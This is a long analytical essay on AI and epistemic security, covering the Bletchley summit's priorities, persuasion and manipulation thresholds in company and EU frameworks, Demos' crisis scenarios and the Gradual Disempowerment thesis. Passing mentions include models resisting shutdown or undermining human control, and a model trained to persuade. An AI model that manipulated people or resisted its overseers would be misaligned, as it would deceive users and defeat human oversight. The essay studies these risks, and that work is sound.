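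Difficulty of measurement probably mattered, but it was not decisive, because the risks that did win attention were also hard to measure. Shevlane and colleagues thought that testing whether a model would reliably behave as intended would be the hardest part of their programme, and they described the system of outside testing as underdeveloped. The government's discussion paper called safety testing ad hoc, with no established standards. Officials responded by setting up an institute to develop better tests. They could have responded to the lack of societal measures in the same way, perhaps by paying for yearly surveys of how people judge true and false warnings.

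### Faster models

The speed of progress is the best-documented reason policy turned to frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-4 only months after GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. According to the UK government, GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. Over the previous decade, the computing power used to train the largest systems had grown 55 million times. Forecasters and machine learning experts had both underestimated the pace.

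The direct dangers also had vivid examples. Anderljung and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They also worried that developers might discover a new model's dangerous abilities only after releasing it. If so, governments had a good reason to act before the next model came out, whereas a slow loss of trust comes with no such deadline.

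Dafoe had explained the reasoning for this choice three years earlier. He wrote that the more one expects rapid progress to give a single AI system decisive power soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the most advanced AI and the groups building it. If one expects AI to change society more as electricity did, both the risks and the opportunities to reduce them are spread more widely. Someone who moved towards the first expectation after seeing GPT-4 would reasonably have changed priorities too.

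But progress also made epistemic threats worse. GPT-4 could write better computer code than its predecessors, and also better propaganda. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems. The first danger it raised was machines flooding information channels with propaganda and untruth.

The societal harms were also no further away than the frontier dangers. Schaake's group was describing risks from systems that already existed, while the summit's roundtable on loss of control concluded that people could control the models of the time fairly easily and that these models did not present an existential risk. Expected timing therefore can't fully explain why frontier dangers took priority. How severe and how new the harm might be mattered at least as much, as did the belief that nobody else was dealing with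 it.

### Researchers who changed jobs

A small field can lose momentum when a few people move. After her doctorate, Seger went to GovAI, where she also worked on frontier models and led a 2023 paper on whether developers should openly release highly capable models. Jess Whittlestone had left Cambridge for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. Dafoe had joined DeepMind in 2021 and later led its work on frontier safety and governance. Shahar Avin, however, was still at CSER in 2023.

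Avin and Whittlestone co-wrote both frontier papers. Dafoe, who had helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which set that idea aside in 2023. Another co-author of that paper was Nahema Marchal, who later led the Google paper on AI systems as "epistemic agents".

Their names on a paper do not show how they divided their time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* has 21 authors and *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24, and each might have spent a few days or a year on the work. *Frontier AI Regulation* also states that being an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Some of them had always worked on both subjects. Avin had co-written work on malicious uses of AI before the 2020 report, and Whittlestone had published a proposal in 2021 for governments to monitor AI development.

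Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he moved to DeepMind because he was already informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and could be more useful inside the company, where he would understand its decisions better and reach more of the people who made them. His 2020 essay had already recommended that experts gain trusted access to those with power "in the room". He did not say that he had come to see structural risks as less important, and he still talked at length in the interview about how military and economic competition pushes people to adopt technologies.

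He left GovAI before ChatGPT existed, so his move was not a reaction to the events of 2023. It may have contributed a little to them, because it put an experienced researcher where he could help develop model testing. It is harder to tell whether the others' moves helped cause the change in policy or resulted from it. They may have turned to frontier models because the jobs were there and officials were asking about them, in which case their moves were as much a result as a cause. No published statement by Seger, Avin or Whittlestone appears to settle this.

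### Laws for platforms

The British government was partly right to say that others were dealing with misinformation. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms and search engines in August 2023, requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to elections and public debate. This is close to what the Cambridge researchers wanted, because a company has to consider how its ranking program affects society even if the program works as designed and nobody has broken a law.

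The UK government noted that the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, was also doing specific work on disinformation and election integrity as part of its Hiroshima process on AI.

British law covered less of the problem. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. The government had earlier dropped its plan to give platforms duties over content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics said this would threaten free speech. The act made it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, with intent to cause real harm, and it required Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation. It did not give platforms a general duty to reduce misinformation among adults.

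The British offence covers some of the people the 2020 report calls adversaries, but none of those it calls blunderers. It would do nothing about an emergency manager who published a chatbot's mistaken weather map, or about residents who had stopped believing alerts. The summit guide's example of domestic work was the government's white paper on AI regulation. The white paper asked existing regulators to apply shared principles and created no new body to look after public knowledge.

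The government announced the transfer of the subject to other processes. But it is an inference that the platform laws in particular persuaded AI safety researchers to leave the subject alone. This is plausible for researchers in Brussels, where the new law was broad, and less plausible for those in London.

### Attacks on misinformation research

In the United States, working on misinformation became politically risky. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics called it a "ministry of truth". The department suspended it within weeks and abolished it that August. From early 2023, Republicans in the House of Representatives demanded documents from university researchers, whom they accused of helping the government censor conservatives. Some researchers also faced lawsuits and threats.

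The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known groups in the field, had lost its leaders and much of its staff by the summer of 2024. Stanford denied that it had closed the observatory because of outside pressure and pointed out that the founding grants were running out. The pressure and the loss of funding may both have mattered, since a centre under investigation has to spend money on lawyers and may struggle to attract new donors.

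This could have made frontier safety more attractive to funders and officials who wanted to avoid a political fight. Both American parties could agree that an AI system should not help terrorists make a biological weapon, but any public body that judged which statements were false would quickly make enemies.

Political pressure is well documented as a cause of harm to misinformation research in the United States, but it is only a possible cause of the change in AI safety. No document described here gives it as a reason for the policy turn, and the timing fits only loosely, since the main decisions of 2023 came before the worst of the damage at Stanford. The Cambridge researchers worked in a country without a comparable campaign, and American authors continued to name disinformation openly in the frontier papers.

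Doubts about the evidence may have had a similar effect. By 2023 some communication researchers were arguing that fears of AI misinformation were exaggerated, and a cautious official could have agreed with them without any political pressure.

### A justified priority or neglect?

One argument for the summit's choice is that many journalists, regulators and charities were already working on misinformation, while very few people in government could test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. A new institute with a few dozen specialists could therefore make more difference to weapons risks than to misinformation. A dangerous model could also cause severe and sudden harm, and governments could take a specific step against it by testing the model before release.

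Diplomacy is another reason, though the organisers did not mention it. The countries at Bletchley included China and Saudi Arabia, which restrict the press, as well as democracies that protect it. They could all agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but they could not have agreed on who decides which information is reliable. A declaration that tried to settle this might have given censors wording to justify their work.

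Critics thought the government had misjudged where its attention was most needed. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *AI Safety Summit* that those concerned with frontier risks already had more money than those defending human rights and democracy, and that Britain did not need to add its weight to the better-funded side. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), a summary of a roundtable held with the government before the summit, warned that concentrating publicly on speculative long-term risks could make people doubt that anyone was handling the present ones.

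The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD 2023), a British public body that supports democracy abroad, made a more fundamental objection. It argued that if AI erodes the foundations of democratic societies, those societies lose the power to control frontier AI. Dafoe had similarly argued in 2020 that democracies which deliberate badly are less likely to shape advanced AI well. If they are right, dealing with the frontier dangers depends partly on public knowledge, so a government can't safely wait to protect that knowledge until it has dealt with them.

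The strength of that objection depends on timing. If dangerous models were a year away and public debate would take decades to deteriorate, it made sense to start with the models. But a rapid loss of trust could have made strict rules impossible if a government needed public support for them within a few years. In 2023, nobody had good estimates of how soon dangerous models would arrive or how quickly public debate would deteriorate.

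Governments could see a first step more easily for frontier models than for epistemic security. A government could ask a handful of companies for access to their next models, but it would have had to consult broadcasters, schools, health services and local councils before it could even describe the state of public knowledge. The charge that governments chose what was easy to regulate is only partly fair, because frontier models were not easy to regulate and Bletchley produced only voluntary agreements.

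On balance, giving one summit a narrow subject was reasonable. Epistemic security was neglected because policymakers treated existing processes as if they covered everything the summit left out. The European law dealt with large platforms, the British law mostly with deliberate falsehoods, and the new institute mainly with models. None of them covered research into whether people would still recognise and act on a true warning. A government could have funded that research without taking specialists away from testing models, so the priority given to frontier risks does not excuse the failure to fund it.

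## What do rules for individual models cover of it?

Rules for frontier models address public knowledge mainly by covering a model's power to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI made persuasion one of its four main risk categories in December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. An EU code of practice included "harmful manipulation" in July 2025, and Google DeepMind set a threshold for it in September. A developer can measure how far a chatbot changes volunteers' opinions. No comparable test exists for a society's ability to tell true from false, so these rules leave out much of what the Cambridge researchers studied.

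### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act on its own. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, as in a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore rated models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

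| Level | The model is about as persuasive as | What OpenAI would do if safeguards left it at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | An ordinary op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Stop developing it |

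OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium in August 2024. It tested some later models on posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to talk them out of an opinion, and compared the models' replies with those of human members.

OpenAI would release a model rated medium even though it expected the effect to resemble hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for politics, marketing or scams. The scale limited how skilled a model's persuasion could be but allowed ordinary persuasion to become almost free, which was one of the Cambridge researchers' main worries. The high level was also vague. The models that beat champion debaters in 2026 had clearly passed the level of a typical person, but it is hard to say whether moving opinions by 13 points makes a chatbot a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI called the thresholds speculative.

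OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. A gradual loss of trust would probably fail the last criterion, unless it were irreversible. Cheap propaganda might well count as new, since OpenAI's definition covers old harms that become possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost.

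OpenAI also argued that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The Cambridge researchers would have agreed, but OpenAI's own measures are narrower. It bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards for recording where content came from. Most of these measures target adversaries, and they would do little about a user who passes on a chatbot's mistake in good faith.

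Fortune (2025) reported that several critics objected to the removal, but that one researcher thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before a model's release. That is reasonable, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

The subject returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with a Californian law and the EU code. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and includes election interference and influence operations. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no level of persuasive skill triggers action. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

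Monitoring, unlike a test of the model, could reveal an operator who runs hundreds of fake accounts through ChatGPT. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, so it would not detect an operator who downloads a free model and trains it to persuade, as researchers did in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios about new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

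In such a test, as Google DeepMind (2026) describes it, researchers record participants' attitudes, then assign each person at random to one of three groups. One group uses no AI. The other two talk to a model that tries to steer them, but in only one of those groups is the model explicitly told to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers measure the participants' attitudes again and observe what they do. This shows how well the model manipulates people, which the company calls efficacy. Researchers also measure propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

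The current threshold is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, at which staff assess how close the model is to the full threshold and plan a response.

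If the model reaches the full threshold, the company develops safeguards such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and moderating accounts. Before general release, staff must write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it. The framework also recommends protecting the model from theft, but not with the most expensive measures. One reason it gives is that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms and that "social defenses" could work against it. The company therefore relies partly on society's epistemic security, which its tests do not measure.

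The 2026 version still labels the manipulation threshold "exploratory". It adds lower levels of concern for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. It classes manipulation as a misuse risk and mentions structural risks only in connection with AI that speeds up AI research.

### The EU code

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can comply with the law by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes assessing manipulation. Marietje Schaake, whose group at Bletchley had asked for "societal metrics", chaired one of the working groups that drafted the chapter, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair.

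Fortune reported that during the drafting, some members of the European Parliament worried that the code would make testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code requires signatories to always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a developer must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable.

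The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A persuasion score measures only part of this. The code sets no common level at which a model becomes too manipulative, and developers define their own. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, will have to judge whether a framework with no levels for manipulation, like OpenAI's, is good enough.

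Companies may choose whether to sign the code, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not. The code is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, but the act also binds companies that don't sign. The main change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for these models. Manipulation is among the risks that their developers must address, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

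In July 2026 the AI Office also discussed with the code's signatories how information about models' real-world use could add to pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information might show that many people rely on one assistant for emergency advice, which laboratory tests would not reveal.

### A hundred models that pass

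A hundred models could all pass a persuasion test and still make a society worse informed. Suppose each writes 10,000 news items a day, and 2% of the items contain a plausible error. None of the items is meant to persuade anyone, so all the models score low for manipulation. Together they produce 20,000 errors a day. If journalists and fact-checkers can find and correct 1,000 a day, 19,000 of each day's errors remain uncorrected.

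One such model would produce 200 errors a day, and people could correct them all. A hundred models would produce 20,000, and since people can correct only 1,000 a day, 19,000 would remain. The harm begins with the sixth model, although it is no worse than the first. Testing the sixth model could not reveal the problem, because the problem is that the models together produce more errors than people can correct.

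Uniform answers create a different problem. Suppose a flooded town has two evacuation routes, and each model recommends the wrong one in 5% of floods. If the models' errors are independent, a resident who asks three models and follows the majority will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the models all make the same errors, the resident will be wrong 5% of the time, as often as if they had asked only one. Every household that asks an AI in those floods will get the same wrong answer, so comparing answers with neighbours won't reveal the error. Each model is right 95% of the time in both cases, so it would get the same score on an accuracy test.

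These figures are invented, and real markets are more complicated. If most people use the same one or two assistants, testing those covers much of what the public reads, which makes rules for models more useful. But relying on so few assistants also makes uniform answers more likely.

Company frameworks can make the combined effect harder to notice. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. If they are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that its own model probably adds little risk. That may be true of each company, but if a hundred companies reason this way, each can add a little to a problem that all of them think already exists. OpenAI has a similar rule for the risks it tracks, but with more conditions, including a public announcement and safeguards that remain stronger than the other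 developer's.

Marchal and colleagues argue that developers and governments need to fundamentally change how they evaluate AI because of the dependence between people and many AI systems. They warn of "epistemic drift" if poorly aligned systems increasingly shape shared knowledge.

### Which of the 2020 themes can a test reach?

A model test deals better with adversaries than with the other three weaknesses in the 2020 report. It can show whether a model would help a propagandist write convincing falsehoods, and whether it refuses when asked. It can also detect some blunders, since a developer can measure how often a model invents facts. But it can't show whether an emergency manager would check a chatbot's weather map before publishing it.

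A test can also cover part of the problem of judging sources, since developers can check whether a model cites real documents, admits uncertainty or pretends to be human. But a resident's ability to recognise a genuine warning among fakes depends on all the other messages they receive and on their past experience of false alarms.

Rules for individual models can do almost nothing about scarce attention, because it depends on how much everyone publishes. For insular communities, a developer can test whether an assistant flatters a user's existing views, but can't learn from such tests why members of a community distrust the health ministry. In North Kivu, there would have been no model to test for persuasion.

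Persuasion scores also don't measure whether the persuasion is good for people. The chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories was persuasive and helpful, but its skill would have counted as a risk on OpenAI's 2023 scale. Google DeepMind and the EU code try to avoid this by adding the word "harmful". Somebody then has to decide what is harmful, which brings back some of the disputes about who judges reliability.

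### Marks on content and duties for platforms

Other rules apply to the content, whichever model produced it. Provenance marking attaches information about an item's origin. C2PA, an industry coalition whose steering committee includes OpenAI, has a standard under which a camera or program adds a signed record of how it made or edited a file. Software can later check the signature and whether anyone has changed the file since. Some developers also hide a watermark in the image or text itself.

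Police in Santa Ana might not have searched for the viper if the man's photograph had kept a mark of this kind and someone had checked it. But taking a screenshot can remove the signed record, and forgers can use tools that add no mark, so a missing mark proves little. A mark also shows only where an item came from, which doesn't settle whether it is true. The false name that spread after the Southport killings was ordinary text, and an accurate label on the Alabama weather map would not have corrected the map's meteorological errors.

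The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must make sure users know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake or AI-written text on a matter of public interest must disclose it, but the text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This lets news sites publish AI-written articles without a label, which is sensible when an editor has checked them well, but readers can't easily tell whether that happened.

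Some existing systems have extra time to add machine-readable marks, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that this extension doesn't cover the other transparency duties. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many marks will survive once people copy and repost the content.

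The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering the combined effect, because a platform's risk assessment covers its whole service, whether people or many different models wrote the posts. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the presidential vote, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over risks to elections. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy a blue tick that made an account look verified. That decision directly addressed one of the Cambridge themes, because people use the tick to judge sources.

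But each platform assesses only its own service. A rumour can begin in a private chat group, reach a chatbot through a little-read website and then appear on television, and none of the companies involved has to assess the whole route.

### The case for rules on models

The best argument for regulating models is that the rules are enforceable. The AI Office knows which company made a model, can ask for its test results and can impose a fine. The rules can also apply before release, when a company can still change its plans, whereas investigations of platforms usually begin after the damage is done.

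Testing models before release would matter most if one became much more manipulative than today's. Suppose a new system could get most people to hand over their savings after one conversation. A persuasion test on a few hundred volunteers would reveal this, and the company could withhold the model before millions used it. The difference between the effects of one model and those of a hundred would then be a secondary concern, because one would be enough to do serious harm.

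Testing how a model changes beliefs also has an advantage over penalties for false statements, because no minister has to decide which news is true. This makes model rules easier to accept in countries where people distrust their government.

These are good reasons to keep the rules and make their thresholds more precise, and they don't rule out testing many models together. The AI Office could put the same 1,000 factual questions to every model it supervises. If each model got 50 wrong and their errors were independent, two models would share only two or three errors on average. If they shared 40, checking one model's answers against another's would protect people much less than they thought. Such a test would be cheap compared with trials on human volunteers. It would measure only uniformity, so the office would still need surveys to learn how many people believed the shared errors and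 acted on them.

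## Where has the work continued since 2023?

Elizabeth Seger continued to work on epistemic security after moving from GovAI to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. According to Futurized, she is the director of CASM, the think tank's digital policy hub, and a research affiliate at Cambridge. At Demos she was writing for British ministers and officials, who could act on the idea but had little reason to ask how it related to human extinction. AI safety researchers also returned to the subject in 2025 and 2026, mostly through other lines of work.

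### The Demos programme

Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) describes public information as a supply chain, which can fail anywhere between the people who gather news and the people who use it. It finds four weak points in the British chain: the massive shift of communication online, weaker news organisations, a higher risk of foreign influence, and gaps in regulation.

Demos recommended that the government analyse the threats afresh, make clear who in government is responsible for epistemic security, update regulation, use media policy to help democratically important information circulate, and protect elections. To protect elections, the government would create a way to call out suspected foreign influence, defend candidates against online threats and restrict political advertising.

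A member of parliament asked whether the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a group of departments and agencies that the previous government set up in 2022, had assessed the paper. Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) records that Dan Jarvis, a minister, answered on 5 June 2025 that his officials had been in touch with Demos to learn more and consider any implications for policy. He also described the Online Safety Act as a key tool. That act puts no general duty on platforms to reduce misinformation among adults, so it could not do much of what Demos wanted.

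Demos also launched an Epistemic Security Network in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Perry*, a profile of the researcher who led the launch, describes it as a policy platform and a home for collective efforts to protect democracy. It is close to the expert network that the Cambridge researchers recommended in 2020. Some work under the Demos name uses the term "epistemic security" more broadly than they did. CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling* summarises a guest report by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin. They treat epistemic security as what defines a democracy's health, and look for it in three activities that citizens must be able to see and trust: verification, deliberation and accountability.

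### Four imaginary crises

In September 2025 Demos and CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government. The experts invented four crises, mapped how the people and organisations in each would affect one another, and added possible interventions to the maps. Seger and five colleagues, including Sam Stockwell of CETaS, published the results in January 2026 as *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*.

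Seger's article for Tech Policy Press explains the financial panic step by step. Hostile states slowly weaken confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Somebody then discovers small, real thefts from bank accounts, and propagandists present them as evidence of a cover-up, so official reassurances stop working. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures spread through messaging apps. Customers withdraw so much money that they overwhelm the banks' systems, and when one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, people take this as proof that the whole system is collapsing.

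Several of these steps have precedents. In 2019 a false rumour about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and customers withdrew money, although the bank was solvent. The rumour was more believable because the bank's share price had fallen. Fraudsters have also used fake videos of Martin Lewis, a British consumer adviser, and one victim put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist.

In another scenario, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes and coordinated disinformation blame a minority community, which leads to retaliatory violence. A third group of failures begins in the courts, where AI helps corrupt digital records until nobody can verify evidence or hold wrongdoers to account. In the remaining scenario, a foreign technology superpower uses its control over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in Britain. This crisis doesn't start with a false belief,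 which stretches the concept, though people who have lost their phones and news sites would soon lack reliable information.

The experts found the same seven areas for intervention in all four scenarios:

- **Local and regional news**, which people may trust in a crisis when they distrust national sources.
- **Media and information literacy**, so that people can find their way through disputed information.
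- **Content and data provenance**, including digital signatures and watermarks.
- **Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure**, for the systems that store and carry information.
- **AI risk management**, for the ways in which advanced systems can distort the production of knowledge.
- **Crisis protocols for online platforms**, which settle beforehand what a company must do when false information threatens to make an emergency worse.
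- **Government and regulatory preparedness**, so that plans for civil emergencies cover failures of information as well as floods and fires.

Seger warns that there are "no silver bullets", and that a gesture such as taking government accounts off X must not distract from harder work. She also presents the seven areas as a guide to spending limited resources, but they are very broad for that purpose. As with the earlier workshops, mapping a crisis can't show how much each remedy would reduce the danger. The crisis protocols are more specific. CETaS pressed a related idea in a separate report a few weeks later, in which, according to Horton, it urged ministers to adopt a crisis response strategy specifically for AI.

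### What changed between 2020 and 2026

The method hardly changed. Both groups invented crisis scenarios, drew systems maps and used red-teaming, and both concluded that separate fixes would fail. Seger is the only person who helped write both the 2020 study and the new one, but the Turing Institute was a partner in both.

The recommendations became more concrete. In 2020 the researchers mostly asked for new methods, research and expertise. The 2026 areas are ones that governments already fund or regulate, such as newspapers, schools and platforms. The 2026 list omits penalties for spreading falsehoods, the most contentious example in 2020, and puts help for the people who produce reliable information first. This is probably an improvement, because a grant to a local newspaper gives officials much less power over what people say than a fine does.

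The definition, by contrast, became looser. The supply chain that Demos describes fits some of the four processes in the 2020 definition better than others. It fits production and distribution well but assessment badly, because a household that receives an accurate flood warning still has to decide whether to believe it, and no supplier can decide for it. Assessment has to depend on media literacy instead. The metaphor also draws attention to the nationality of suppliers, as when *Epistemic security 2029* refers to chains "within the UK". That focus is useful for addressing foreign control of infrastructure, but less useful in a pandemic, when the best information may come from a laboratory abroad.

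AI plays a larger part in the crises than it did in 2020. It produces the deepfakes in the financial panic and corrupts the records in the legal crisis. But AI risk management is only one of the seven areas, and nearly all the others would be worth pursuing even if progress in AI stopped.

Catastrophic risk has mostly dropped out of the argument. Seger's 2023 case rested on a rising threshold and did not assume that the threats would get much worse. In the abstract of the 2026 report, she gives almost the opposite reason, that epistemic security is becoming "ever more difficult to defend". She mentions pandemics and climate change, but the project aims to strengthen the UK's information ecosystems. The change may reflect a British think tank's purpose. It also makes the case easier to argue, because the case no longer depends on showing how an event such as a bank run could threaten humanity.

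### Did the earlier exercises predict anything?

Seger writes in her article that similar exercises "have previously been predictive" of communication failures during COVID-19 and of dynamics like those of the Southport riots. If so, that is a reason to take the four new scenarios more seriously.

The evidence that the scenarios anticipated COVID-19 is thin. According to *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, the new report refers to a 2018 scenario in which a pandemic brought speculation about its origin, a great deal of disinformation and a heavier burden on health services. That resembles what happened in 2020, but the study appeared during the pandemic, and CSER's earlier activity reports don't describe the scenarios. The participants may well have imagined exactly what Seger says they did, but outsiders cannot check how much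 detail they had written down before the pandemic.

The idea was also not unusual at the time. While the workshops were under way, disbelief was probably already hampering the Ebola response in North Kivu. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University and two partners staged Event 201, a public exercise about a fictional coronavirus pandemic, and devoted part of it to false information. That exercise is a better example of documented foresight about COVID-19.

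The dates support Seger on Southport, because the list of scenarios was published almost four years before the riots. The closest scenario is a "xenophobic ethnic cleansing". This is too large and too vague as a forecast of Southport, since it does not include a murder, a false name for the attacker or three days without official information. The scenario also had a recent precedent. In August 2018, weeks before the first workshop, false rumours spread about a fatal stabbing in the German city of Chemnitz, and far-right crowds attacked people they took for foreigners.

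It is also easy to score a few hits with a list of broad scenarios. Suppose there are six, and each has a 30% chance that something resembling it will happen within six years. If they are independent, the chance that at least two come true is

1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 58%

so a group with no special foresight would have two successes to report more often than not. These figures are invented, but they show why one has to count the misses as well.

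The new scenarios could provide a fairer test, because they were published in January 2026. That summer, violence followed a stabbing in Belfast after disinformation and calls to action had spread online with footage of the attack. This somewhat resembles the scenario about false blame, although no chemicals were involved, but after Southport almost anyone could have expected it. Seger writes that the financial scenario hasn't happened only because the right factors have not yet aligned, which makes it harder to test, since one could say the same of any disaster. A stated probability, say for a run on a British bank before 2030 that starts with false information, would let people find out later whether the method works. The scenarios can still be useful preparation if it doesn't.

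### What the government took up

Demos had a new chance to influence British policy in the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In July, in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, Perry (2026) asked him to chair the taskforce himself and publish a strategy for a resilient information ecosystem. She wanted the government to plan for information crises as it does for other civil emergencies, and Ofcom to enforce crisis protocols that platforms could otherwise treat as voluntary. She also proposed an elections code for platforms and new AI legislation to deal with chatbots that invent facts about elections. She credited Starmer's government with funding local news but thought its efforts too small.

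A month later Demos published its priorities for 2026 to 2029, by Perry, Azzurra Moores and Flynn Devine. Demos argues that Britain's information environment has become more vulnerable in the eighteen months since the first paper, and that the "democratic emergency" needs more than gradual improvement. It asks for departments to act together to secure information supply chains, confront unaccountable corporate power and dependence on foreign suppliers, revive trusted and local news, and update regulation.

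In his first week, Burnham had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and made the culture department the lead for "information resilience". In *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, three researchers welcome the change because seven departments had shared the subject, and the abolished one had been trying to attract investment from the technology companies whose platforms it was supposed to police. They add that someone still has to write a strategy and give officials the power to carry it out.

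At the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) describes the centre's targets as Russian disinformation and AI-driven fakes. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said it would also "mobilise trusted voices across civil society" (*Britain sets up unit to combat disinformation from Russia, AI*, The Straits Times). *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Cabinet Office was understood to be leading the early work.

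The clearer division of responsibility and the new centre both resemble what Demos had asked for, but it is unclear whether Demos influenced either. The centre covers only a small part of epistemic security. It is meant to counter foreign adversaries, so it would not address accidental chatbot errors, the decline of local newspapers or justified distrust of a health ministry.

Even the narrow task of the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) will be hard to define. Big Brother Watch supports action against hostile states but wants it strictly limited to overseas threats and overseen by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, because earlier units had recorded lawful criticism of the government. Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) reported in November that the centre's remit was still undefined. It also shows why a limit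 to overseas threats may not hold. After the Southport murders, only 6 of the 20 leading Telegram channels that spread riot content were based in the UK. Rumours passed in both directions between foreign channels and British users.

Alliance4Europe proposes acting against fake accounts, cloned websites and paid amplification, regardless of the content. This would spare officials from ruling on what is true, and it would protect a British citizen who sincerely repeats a Russian claim. But it would not have stopped the false name in Southport from spreading among real people who believed it.

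### Losing influence a little at a time

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues drew AI safety researchers' attention back to the slow effects of AI on society with their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power.

Their argument starts from the fact that governments, economies and cultures need people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have a reason to treat people tolerably well. If AI does more of the work, that reason weakens. For example, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from its citizens, and companies that grow rich on AI can press it for laws that suit them. Each step may look sensible, because anyone who refuses to use AI loses to a competitor who uses it. People might keep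 their votes and property rights on paper but become less and less able to use them.

In this account, AI could come to produce most of the culture and news that people consume, and people who depend on AI to explain the world may not notice that they are losing influence. Good information would not be enough to prevent that loss, because workers who know that an employer no longer needs them can still have nothing to bargain with. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, damaged institutions eventually collapse after a shock, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that could happen while the economy is booming.

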